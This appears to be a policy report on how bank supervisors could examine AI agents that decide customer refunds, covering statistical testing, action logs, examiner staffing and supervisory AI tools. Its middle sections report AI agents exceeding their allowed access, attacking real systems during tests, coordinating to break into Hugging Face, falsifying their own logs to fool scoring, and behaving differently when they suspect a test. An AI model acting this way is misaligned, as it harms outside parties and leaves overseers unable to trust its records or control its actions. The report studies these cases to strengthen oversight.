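The OCC's *Home Mortgage Disclosure* says US lenders have to report each mortgage application, with details such as the applicant's race, sex and income and the reasons for any denial. *Statistical Analysis and Modeling for Fair Lending and Compliance* (Pocock, Fang and Dietrich, 2007) traces the requirement to report race and sex to a 1989 change in the law, which gave supervisors the data to look for statistical patterns. The OCC's *Statistical Analysis and Modeling for Risk Assessment* (2008) describes the OCC's move to statistical models. When the OCC examined its largest mortgage lenders in 1993, 20 examiners spent six weeks on a sample of 2,000 files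 and recorded 120 facts in a database. OCC economists tested a statistical model in 1994, and when examiners returned to large banks in 1995 with a model built on such a database, the work took six examiners six weeks.

According to the OCC handbook, the agency screens mortgage data every year and uses the results to help choose what to examine. Before analysing a bank's data, examiners compare a sample of entries with the loan files and may require the bank to correct its data. Economists then build a statistical model to estimate how much each factor, such as income or debt, affects the lending decision. If applicants from one group do worse after the model allows for those factors, the bank has to explain why. Examiners may also read some files by hand to look for data errors and factors that the model left out.

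Factors missing from the model can make its results misleading. Dietrich (2003), an OCC economist, found that it is inappropriate to generalise about the direction of the resulting bias, so an examiner can't assume that a missing factor always makes a bank look worse than it is. The same would be true of refunds. For example, if customers who write in Spanish attach receipts less often and the bank's data do not record receipts, the model would show a gap between Spanish and English claims even if the agent treated every receipt the same way.

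US supervisors' commitment to this kind of testing has weakened. In 2025 the OCC stopped examining banks for "disparate impact", where a neutral policy has unequal effects. But the OCC (2025) said it would keep analysing mortgage data for evidence that banks treat similar applicants differently, and the amended handbook still describes the models. Bloomberg Law's *Bank Regulator Stops Hunting for Unintentional Bias Under Trump* therefore seems to go too far in reporting that examiners would have to find overt discrimination rather than analyse loan books statistically. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Pauses Fair Lending Exams Even as It Probes ‘Debanking’* (2025) reported that the OCC had also put off all fair-lending examinations until the end of January 2026. The method's long record doesn't show how much examiners use it today.

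To apply the method to the refund agent, the bank would need to record the same fields for every claim, including the customer's evidence. Much of that evidence is in customers' messages, which somebody would have to turn into data. Mortgage lenders record standard fields because the law lists them, but no similar list exists for AI agents' decisions.

The examiner would also need a clear test of what counts as an error. Fair-lending reviews largely avoid that question. According to the OCC handbook, examiners compare files to decide whether the bank treated similar applicants alike, not whether it made the correct credit decision. Such a comparison could expose the problem with Spanish-language claims, but it would miss a fault that made the agent equally bad at deciding everyone's claims. More generally, the PCAOB standard warns auditors that they can apply a procedure to every transaction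 and still fail to detect an error if the procedure is the wrong one.

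## Can examiners trust the records, explanations and tests?

Even with the right procedure, an examiner relies on evidence from the bank. The bank writes the policies, the agent's software logs its actions, and the agent gives the reasons for its decisions. A continuous feed would give a supervisor the same records sooner. Examiners are used to relying on the firms they examine, but an agent differs from a refunds clerk in two ways. Its explanations of its own reasoning are less reliable than they look, and an examiner can test the agent far more thoroughly than she could test a person.

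### Documents

A policy or an inventory of AI tools shows what the bank intended and roughly when. It is better evidence against the bank than for it, because an inventory that omits the refund agent shows that whoever maintains the list missed a system that moves money, while one that includes the agent shows very little about how the agent behaves. Examiners usually learn more from documents the bank produced for its own use, such as test results and incident reports, than from those it wrote with an examiner in mind.

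The examiner may no longer be able to take those more revealing papers away. In July 2026 the three US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, agreed on a common way to handle "highly sensitive information" in examinations. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) gives four examples: network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break into a system), technical details of specific weaknesses in IT controls, and succession plans. The agencies had reason to be careful. More than a year earlier, the OCC had told Congress that intruders had gained access to highly sensitive information, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). The agencies now promise to notify affected banks of a serious breach within 72 hours of establishing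 that it probably happened and which banks it affects.

When an examiner requests documents, the bank can now mark any it considers highly sensitive. The examiner discusses the claim with the bank and, if she accepts it, chooses how to limit what the agency collects. She might read the document at the bank, view it on the bank's own systems, or accept a redacted or summarised version. She can still obtain a copy for the supervisory record if she needs one and her superiors approve. The approach also covers community banks, according to the OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026). The federal bank regulatory agencies (2026) stressed in their press release that they would have access to the information throughout an examination.

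At the refund bank, the category would probably include a report by hired testers on how they talked the agent into paying false claims, and any memo describing the $50,000 gap in its limits. The examiner loses little by reading a twenty-page report at the bank. A summary is a worse substitute, because its writer decides what she doesn't see. The approach would do the most damage if banks applied it to action logs, which she needs to search with her own software. The agencies' examples don't include logs, but the list is open-ended, and *For Examiner Eyes Only*, by the US securities industry association SIFMA, favours more sharing through firm-controlled access.

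### Action logs

A log is complete if it has an entry for everything the agent did. The examiner can't establish this by reading the log, because an unrecorded action may leave no visible gap. She has to start from a record the agent didn't produce. For refunds, she could pick 100 payments from the payment system and look for each one in the log. For rejected claims, which produce no payment, she would start from customers' incoming messages. Checking log entries against payments would catch invented entries but not missing ones.

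Chained hashes reveal later changes to log entries, but an unaltered log can still be incomplete or false.

A search can also miss incidents because it leaves out some of the relevant records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did and wrote during a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed these transcripts in August while assembling records for the AI evaluator METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant,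 and found nothing else as serious.

When the bank says it has handed over all of the refund agent's logs, the examiner should ask how it identified them. Anthropic had strong reasons to find the missing set, but found it only because it had to prepare the records for an outsider.

Even a complete and unaltered log leaves out a lot. An entry such as "claim rejected: customer authorised the payment" shows which reason the agent recorded, but doesn't prove that this reason led to the rejection. If a supplier's agent checked the customer's document, the bank's log may contain only the result. Guda and colleagues had this problem with their identity-checking agents, one of which fetched documents, another reasoned about them and a third combined the results. To reconstruct a decision, they had to record the messages between agents, because none of the software frameworks they used produced an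 adequate record of each decision on its own. Such gaps matter legally for credit decisions in the US, where a lender that turns down an applicant must give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered.

### The agent's explanations

The examiner could ask the agent why it rejected a claim, or read the reasoning it wrote while deciding. Reed and colleagues warn that neither the answer nor the written reasoning may reflect the real reason. It is hard to measure how often they do, because nobody can observe the real reason directly. But researchers can change what a model knows and check whether its behaviour changes as you would expect from its statements.

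The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after an incident of its own. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether it attacked because it believed this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

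The researchers took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on to continue its task, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In one set of runs, the model continued the task with simulated tools, so it could do no harm. In another, the researchers asked it about the maintainer and the rules of the exercise. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

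An examiner who had interviewed Mythos 5 would therefore have heard the right answer and still wrongly concluded that the model would not attack. Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear in three of them. The models' written reasoning was not much more help than their answers. Depending on the model, real-world harm was considered at all in 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack.

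The researchers tested only one hacking scenario, with the models' usual cyber safeguards turned off, and the result doesn't show how often a refund agent's stated reasons would be wrong. But it gives examiners good reason to treat a model's answer to a question as weak evidence of what the same model will do in the middle of a long task.

Written reasoning may also become less complete. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, including a model's need to write out its working, and that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The previous best among the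 models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. A maths problem is not much like a disputed card payment, but if a claim takes an employee three minutes, a model could well decide it without writing anything down.

Written reasoning can still be revealing. According to 凤凰网, the reasoning of OpenAI's agents remained transparent when they tried to alter the records of their own runs and weaken the company's monitoring of its internal work.

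Examiners can still use an agent's explanations as leads. If the explanation for a rejected claim is a missing receipt, the examiner can add a receipt and run the claim again. If the agent still rejects it, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

### Running the agent on the examiner's own cases

An examiner can have an agent decide the same claim ten times with no memory of its earlier attempts, which no clerk could do. This may be the biggest advantage that agents give supervisors.

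Suppose an examiner writes 200 refund claims with clear right answers and has a translator put each into Spanish. The bank sets up a copy of the agent with a dummy payment system and runs all 400 claims ten times each. That is 4,000 decisions, or five days of the agent's normal work, but several copies running side by side could finish overnight. Unlike customers' real claims, the two versions of each claim differ only in language. If the agent gets 2% of the English versions wrong and 25% of the Spanish ones, language is almost certainly the cause.

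The ten repetitions show whether the agent is consistent on a given claim. They don't make up for a narrow choice of claims, so an examiner with a fixed budget should usually test more claims rather than repeat each one more often. She can also test situations that have not happened yet, such as a customer pretending to be a bank employee.

All this assumes that the copy matches the agent that customers deal with, including its model version, instructions, tools and access to customers' histories. The examiner can check this by including a few hundred past claims from the log in the test. If the live agent rejected 30% of them and the copy rejects 22%, either something differs between the two or the agent is less consistent than the bank thought. She should also keep her own claims secret until the test begins, because a bank that saw them early could adjust the agent to pass.

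### When a model recognises the test

A model may also work out that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes how some models can then underperform on tests of their abilities, or appear safer and more cooperative than they are.

Recent models very often consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, describes the institute's latest findings. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), 凤凰网 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment on the Mythos 5 incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them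 to trust the results.

There is less evidence that models act on the possibility that they are being tested than that they consider it. Anthropic looked for signs of test recognition inside Mythos 5.2 during its own audits. It judged that in 43% of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because an examiner who knows only that 43% of the results are suspect can't correct for it.

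Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many but mentioned them less often. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings to look for recognition that the model doesn't put into words. A bank that rents its model from a provider usually can't give an examiner this access.

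The direction of the effect seems to depend on what the model thinks is at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models which suspected a test of their alignment generally did not attack. They think this may partly explain why Opus 5.5, the one model without the gap between words and actions, did so well. Yet Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as part of a simulation and used this to justify harming them. A model that often suspects a test will sometimes be wrong, and may then harm a real customer because it thinks the situation is harmless practice. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said that the situation is not real.

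Most of an examiner's questions about a refund agent are less affected by this problem than alignment tests are. If the agent misreads a common Spanish phrase, knowing that it is being tested won't help it read the phrase correctly, although it might take more care. But an agent that suspects someone is watching could avoid exceeding its permissions or concealing a mistake from the bank's staff. The examiner should therefore be very worried by a bad result on those questions but only slightly reassured by a good one.

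An examiner can check the test against real decisions without knowing whether the agent recognised the test claims. Suppose the agent gets 2% of the test claims wrong, but staff re-decide a random sample of its live claims and find errors in 6%. Then the test is not representative, whatever the reason. Rare misconduct produces too few live cases for this comparison, so the examiner may have to wait until something goes wrong and then investigate.

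### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents is the best-documented example of outsiders examining agents after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some found a way to communicate, and a large group then broke into Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, work at its offices. METR took no payment, though OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of AI use for the analysis. The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI agreed to seven questions in advance, limited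 the period to 26 June–13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

The investigation was planned for two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could learn little from them about agents that behaved differently. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and provided a much broader set. In all, the investigators had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

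METR checked whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the action that had sent each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the records covered a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts were missing a small part, often because of technical resets.

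METR also found that in more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified the record of some of their actions. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents were apparently trying to fool the automated scoring of their tasks, not human investigators. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler falsification. This is perhaps the most important result for a supervisor, because it means that a log is trustworthy only if the agent can't influence how the system writes it.

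The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and they checked what they could by hand. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One analyst missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two data sets. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR admits that it might not have detected deliberate deception by its AI analysts.

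The investigation still established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR reconstructed the sequence of events over several days and showed that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. These findings draw on messages and actions that the investigators could compare with each other. METR also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored and were less interested in stealing answers. That conclusion deserves somewhat less confidence because it relies more on the agents' written reasoning, although it is consistent with the agents already having a way to produce the answers.

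METR could not establish why the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI had shut down the model that ran about 95% of them, so the investigators could not rerun it with different information, as AISI did with Mythos 5. A bank faces the same obstacle when its provider withdraws an old model version. The agreed terms also excluded three questions that a bank examiner would normally put first: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

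OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

Some readers doubted that METR's work was independent. In LessWrong comments on the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one objected to the narrow scope and to the use of a model that had taken part in the incident. Another argued that METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. METR partly concedes the second point, writing that it was aware, when making judgement calls about the text, that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. It stands by its conclusions.

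The OCC would not have that problem at a national bank, because it has a legal right to the bank's records, chooses its own questions and can return without an invitation. Its position is weaker when the model provider holds the evidence. Legal access also would not have reduced the volume of METR's transcripts. Three specialists with $400,000 worth of AI use spent six days on roughly one week of activity, and still could not check most of their AI analysts' findings.

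## Do supervisors have enough people with the right skills?

No supervisor has the staff to repeat METR's investigation at every bank. Even checking a bank's controls requires examiners who have time and some technical skill. The OCC and the FDIC have each shrunk by about a fifth since the start of 2025.

### Examiners and firms

The OCC had about 2,070 examiners in the year to September 2025. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Financial Statements* (2026) includes the agency's annual report for that year, which gives a total of 3,138 employees, 66% of them examiners. The "more than 2,000" on one OCC web page is therefore closer than the figure of more than 2,500 still on its home page.

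The number has probably fallen since. In its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, the OCC forecasts the equivalent of 2,767 full-time staff for the 2026 financial year, down from 3,482 the year before. If two-thirds of them are still examiners, there are about 1,800. That is fewer than two for each of the 961 banks and 49 branches and agencies of foreign banks they supervise, and the largest banks take up whole teams. In June the agency offered staff buyouts ahead of another round of job cuts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart* (2026).

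The FDIC shrank from more than 6,300 employees to just over 5,000 during 2025, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). Those totals include the people who wind up failed banks, so the FDIC has considerably fewer examiners for the 2,772 banks it supervises. It has also reduced the amount of supervisory work, with plans for fewer targeted reviews and fewer dedicated examiners at banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets. It now examines most banks with $350 million to $3 billion in assets less often for consumer compliance.

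The Federal Reserve has also been reorganising, and finished restructuring its oversight unit in June, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). In *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, Berry (2026) reported in October that the Fed was regrouping supervision into five regions and planned to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards.

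State agencies supervise 3,472 banks, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS). Those with federal deposit insurance also have a federal supervisor, usually the FDIC, so state and federal totals overlap. The UK's FCA is responsible for far more firms. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) puts the number at about 35,500, with some 60,000 more to come as the FCA takes over anti-money-laundering supervision, mainly of lawyers and accountants.

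### Ten thousand hours or four weeks

An examiner needs a random sample of up to 300,000 actions to have a good chance of catching a failure that affects one action in 100,000. At two minutes each, reading them takes 10,000 hours. A full-time examiner works perhaps 1,800 hours a year, so checking one agent for one year takes about five and a half examiner-years. The OCC charges $137 an hour for special examinations, according to OBA's *OCC lowers semiannual assessment rates* (2025), so the check would cost $1.37 million. If each of the OCC's 961 banks ran one such agent, checking them every year would take about 5,300 full-time examiners, roughly three times the OCC's whole examining staff.

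A routine account lookup would take less than two minutes to read and a disputed rejection would take more, but the idea would be impractical at any plausible reading time. Even at 30 seconds an item, the reading would occupy about three-quarters of the OCC's examiners.

Reviewing the controls over the refund agent is a much smaller job. The hours in this table are rough guesses, but they cover most of the checks an examiner would use to determine whether the bank can find and fix its agent's mistakes.

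| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read the agent's policy, risk rating, test results and audit papers | 20 |
| Compare its access rights with the policy; watch tests of the $500 limit and the shutdown | 16 |
| Trace 100 payments and 100 customer messages to the action log, at 5 minutes each | 17 |
| Decide 118 past claims again, half of them in Spanish, at 12 minutes each | 24 |
| Write 200 test claims, run them on a copy of the agent and check the results | 40 |
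| Interview staff and write up the findings | 40 |
| Total | 157 |

So one examiner could do the review in about four weeks, for around $21,500 at the OCC's rate. Reviewing each of the 961 banks once would take about 84 examiners for a year, a little under 5% of the OCC's examiners.

Examiners' work grows with the number of agents, but not with how many actions each one takes. If every bank had ten agents that could move money or decide customers' cases, reviewing each agent separately would take nearly half of the OCC's examiners. Agents that share a payment limit and a log would take less time each. But the FCA would need about 3,100 examiner-years to review one agent at each of its 35,500 firms, so it would have to choose a small share of firms or find a much quicker method.

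Sanneh (2026) reported in September, in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*, that Comptroller Gould was also capping the number of days OCC examiners can spend at the banks they oversee. Four weeks spent on an AI agent would then leave less time for the bank's loans, unless the examiner could do most of the work remotely.

### Expertise

Perhaps 50 of the 157 hours call for technical skill, to work out what the agent's credentials actually permit, search the log with software, and confirm that the copy of the agent matches the live one. An examiner with twenty years' experience in commercial loans may be excellent at judging a bank's managers but unable to do any of this. The other hours need someone who knows refund law and can tell whether a rejection was justified, which an AI engineer usually can't. A supervisor could therefore have plenty of examiners but nobody able to do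 the technical work, and if it hired engineers in their place, it could lose the people who can judge the agent's decisions.

Training is slow compared with the technology. New examiners train for three years, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General. A recruit who started in March 2024 would finish in March 2027, and in the first two of those years AI models became able to complete much longer tasks, according to METR's measurements. Much of what examiners learn, such as how to test a control or question a manager, will not go out of date. Supervisors would have to teach the technical part in short courses, repeated every year or so. CSBS expanded its training for state examiners in 2025, and a forum of state and federal supervisors that year discussed how to assess AI models.

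Meanwhile, experienced people are leaving. Of the FDIC staff who remained in February 2026, 797, or 17%, could retire during the year. Presidential directives in 2025 froze hiring and then limited agencies to one new employee for every four who left. The problem began before the cuts. An inspector general's assessment, covered in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, found that attrition at the FDIC was rising and that the agency "has been unable to close the attrition gap through hiring".

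In June 2025 the inspector general found that the FDIC's succession planning had no senior executive behind it and no clearly defined roles, which held back any agency-wide programme. PYMNTS's *Bank Examiner Shortage Looms Amid Changing Risk Landscape* reported that the FDIC's review of succession planning was on hold, so it was unclear when the agency would start rebuilding its supply of examiners.

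Pay is probably a bigger obstacle to hiring AI specialists than to hiring examiners. In the 2025 financial year, the OCC spent an average of about $182,000 on salary per full-time post, before benefits. That is high for a public agency, but AI companies offer experienced engineers far more. The OCC could afford to compete for a few of them. It gets no appropriation from Congress, and at the end of September 2025 it had about $1.76 billion in reserve, more than a year's spending. Thirty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, a little over 1% of its budget. It is less clear whether its pay rules would allow this, and whether its examiners would accept colleagues earning nearly three times the average salary.

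An agency with little technical expertise may also struggle to recognise it in others. Gould (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in February that the OCC had hired a "fraudulent" chief financial technology officer in 2022 and had taken nearly two years to find and stop a breach of its email. The OCC has since hired a new head of technology.

### Borrowing expertise

A shared team of specialists looks like the cheapest remedy. If a specialist did the 50 technical hours for each agent and ordinary examiners did the rest, one specialist could cover 36 agents a year, and 27 specialists could cover one agent at every OCC bank. The three federal bank supervisors already jointly examine the largest technology companies that serve banks. But the FDIC Office of Inspector General could not conclude whether that programme evaluates those companies' risks effectively, because the FDIC had set no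 measurable goals for it. The effectiveness of a shared AI team could easily be just as hard to judge.

State agencies have more to gain from pooling specialists, because a small state may have only one or two banks with agents as powerful as the refund agent. Through CSBS, they already share an examination system, training, and the AI examination guide they published in September. But common tools don't mean that everyone works the same way, and CSBS was still adding features in 2025 to get more states to use the shared system. A state would also need a legal arrangement to let another state's specialist read a bank's customer records.

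Outside experts are useful for advice. CSBS has set up an eight-member AI advisory group drawn from universities, non-profit organisations and the financial industry. CSBS lists half of them as executives of companies, including a data firm and two businesses that work on AI for lenders. That mix is reasonable for discussing policy but would be poor for examining particular banks, some of which could be the members' customers.

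Secondments make the same difficulty worse. An engineer on loan from a bank or a model provider would know how firms build agents, but she would return to her employer after a year. The supervisor could keep her off work involving her employer, its competitors and its suppliers. But most banks rent their models from a few providers, so an engineer from one of those providers would have to stay out of many examinations. She might be more useful training examiners than examining firms herself.

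### Auditors paid by the bank

Requiring each bank to hire an independent auditor to test its agents could add more hours than any other remedy. The supervisor would read the auditor's report, redo some of the work and spend its own time on banks whose results looked bad or suspiciously good. A bank that might earn $80 million a year can afford a $21,500 review, or even one at three times that price.

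As in audits of company accounts, the auditor has a conflict of interest because it wants the bank to hire it again, and a harsh report makes that less likely. The bank's power to choose and dismiss the auditor matters more than the fact that it pays. Fees from banks also supply about 94% of the OCC's funding, but a bank that dislikes its examiner can't choose another one without changing its charter and moving to a different supervisor.

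Most of the usual safeguards deal with this directly. The supervisor can approve or appoint the auditor, set the scope of the work, and receive the report at the same time as the bank. UK law already allows the FCA to do much of this when it orders a "skilled person" review, which the firm pays for. For audits of listed companies, US law also bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the same client and requires the lead partner to step aside after five years. A public body, the PCAOB, inspects the auditors' work.

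An AI auditor would also need to be barred from testing controls it designed, such as the refund agent's, because the firms with the right skills are often the ones that help banks install agents.

These measures reduce auditors' incentive to please the bank, but they don't guarantee good work or create expertise. The UK's audit regulator, for example, has found audits in which staff tested too few items. If only a few hundred people can test AI agents properly, auditors, banks and supervisors will all compete to hire them. A supervisor also needs enough skill of its own to notice a bad audit, so audits paid for by firms can help a specialist team cover more work but can't replace the team.

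### Whether fewer examiners could do better

Gould argues, in response to the staffing figures, that examiners were doing too much of the wrong work. In his February testimony, he promised supervision based on "examiner judgment, not arbitrary checklists". In *One Year Accomplishments*, Gould (2026) told OCC staff in July that the agency would use AI to reach conclusions faster, send examiners where the risk is, and check larger banks' balance sheets more directly. In return, it would expect banks' decision-makers to be more attentive and fix problems sooner. By November, he had promised to "double down" on the changes over the next two years, according to Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026).

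This argument has some merit. The OCC's costs rose from $6.79 per $100,000 of bank assets in 2021 to $7.45 in 2024, while the share of its banks with one of the two best overall ratings fell from 96% to 94%. The extra spending did not clearly make banks healthier, though rising interest rates and tougher examiners could both explain the lower ratings. Some of the workload has also gone away for good reasons. The FDIC attributes part of its reduction to the falling number of banks, and says its planned number of examiners can still do every full examination the law requires. An examiner who no longer has to test flood-insurance files on a fixed schedule could spend that time examining an AI agent.

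Research on bank failures fits the case for concentrating on financial risk. According to CSBS's summary, *Supervising Failing Banks*, by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, found that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy and that timely action makes the failures less costly. Examiners seem to be good at this job, so it would be sensible to protect the staff who do it.

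But while a failing bank's accounts show signs of trouble, an agent that wrongly rejects refunds makes the accounts look slightly better. Under Gould's plan, the time examiners save would go largely to the balance sheets of bigger banks. The $8 billion bank whose agent handles refunds falls under the OCC's community bank division, which aims to examine less. Fewer examiners with a narrower job might do that job better and still never look at the agent. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what examinations are for, which a staffing study can't settle.

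In *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*, Campbell (2026) reported that Bowman, at the Federal Reserve, saw early findings from a review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure as support for new reporting practices among Fed supervisors. She had commissioned the review herself. A finding that supervisors reported badly would be a reason to change how they report, but it would not show that fewer supervisors would have done better.

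Ratings can't be used to answer the question, because the examiners award them. If a smaller staff misses more problems, the ratings will improve. The OCC could run a better test by picking 30 banks at random shortly after their normal examinations and sending in a second team, with AI specialists, to see what the first one missed. Thirty agent reviews would take less than three examiner-years. If the second teams found little of importance, that would be strong evidence for Gould's position. If they kept finding agents with $50,000 holes in their limits, the cuts would be hard to defend even on grounds of financial risk.

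Congress has also created a natural comparison by raising the limit for the 18-month examination cycle to $6 billion. Banks just under and just over the limit are similar in most ways, but supervisors examine the larger ones every year. If agents' faults go undetected noticeably longer at the smaller banks, more frequent examinations are helping to find them sooner. A clear answer will probably take several years, because there are not many banks of that size, the change dates only from September 2026, and somebody has to record when each fault began.

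## How well have supervisors' own AI tools worked?

A supervisor with too few examiners can try to offset some of the shortage with software. Suptech (supervisory technology) refers to the data and software tools, including AI, that supervisors use in their own work. Many supervisors now have some, but their published results tend to show how much time a tool saves rather than how often it is right.

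### What the adoption figures count

The *State of SupTech Report 2025*, by the University of Cambridge's SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions, has the widest count. It found 197 financial authorities in 140 countries with at least one suptech tool, according to Wellington and Resch's *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*. Fifty-four authorities had reported using suptech in 2022. Part of the increase may come from better counting, since some supervisors have used software to analyse banks' accounts since the 1990s.

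An authority can count as using suptech if it has just one tool, even one without AI. In *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from CGAP (a research partnership hosted by the World Bank), the summary says that 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% in emerging and developing ones use AI-powered suptech, but the body gives those percentages for suptech of any kind. The body is probably right, because surveys about working AI tools find much lower rates.

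In the trade publication Central Banking's 2026 benchmark, about three-quarters of 35 institutions said they used AI for supervision, up from 24.2% a year earlier (*Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*). Summarising documents was the most common use. The large increase is plausible because staff can start summarising with a chatbot without waiting for a big IT project. But 35 is a small group, and some of the change may come from different institutions answering each year.

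Reported adoption is much lower when supervisors are asked about full deployment or sustained use. In *Making suptech work*, Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2024 survey for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Of the 76 authorities that answered a question about AI, five had fully deployed an AI tool, and another 26 were exploring or piloting one. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for the credit-rating company S&P Global, report a 2025 survey of 148 supervisors about generative AI, the kind that writes text. Only 2% of them described sustained use.

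| Source | Authorities | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of SupTech Report 2025*, in Wellington and Resch | Financial authorities worldwide | At least one suptech tool, with or without AI | 197 authorities |
| Central Banking | 35 institutions, 2026 | Any use of AI for supervision | About 74% |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | 76 authorities, 2024 | A fully deployed AI tool | 6.6% |
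| Fernández and colleagues | 148 supervisors, 2025 | Sustained use of generative AI | 2% |

All four figures could be accurate, because an examiner can use AI even if her agency has no AI system that looks for problems at banks. For example, she might save an afternoon by asking a chatbot to summarise a bank's 200-page policy.

Progress also varies with the kind of supervision. Gambacorta and colleagues found more working tools in the supervision of banks' financial soundness than in any other area. Tools for checking how firms treat their customers, which supervisors would need for a refund agent, were mostly still trials or prototypes.

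### Brazil's early-warning system

The best evidence that suptech changes what banks do comes from Brazil, and it predates the current wave of AI. Since the end of 2010, the central bank's software has continuously monitored the accounts that banks and other lenders submit. It compares each institution with its own past and with similar institutions, and checks whether its figures are consistent. For example, it might raise an alert if the deposits at a bank's branches did not add up to the total the bank reported.

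An analyst investigates each alert and passes it to the supervisors responsible for the institution, who decide how to respond. The response can be anything from an email to a visit. The central bank does not publish these interventions or attach a penalty to them. Half the institutions resolved the problem within about 25 days.

Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, studied 1,285 institutions that lend to companies. Supervisors intervened at least once at 204 of them between 2010 and 2022. Over the two years after an intervention, the bad loans these institutions reported and the money they set aside to cover losses each rose by about 20% relative to institutions without an intervention.

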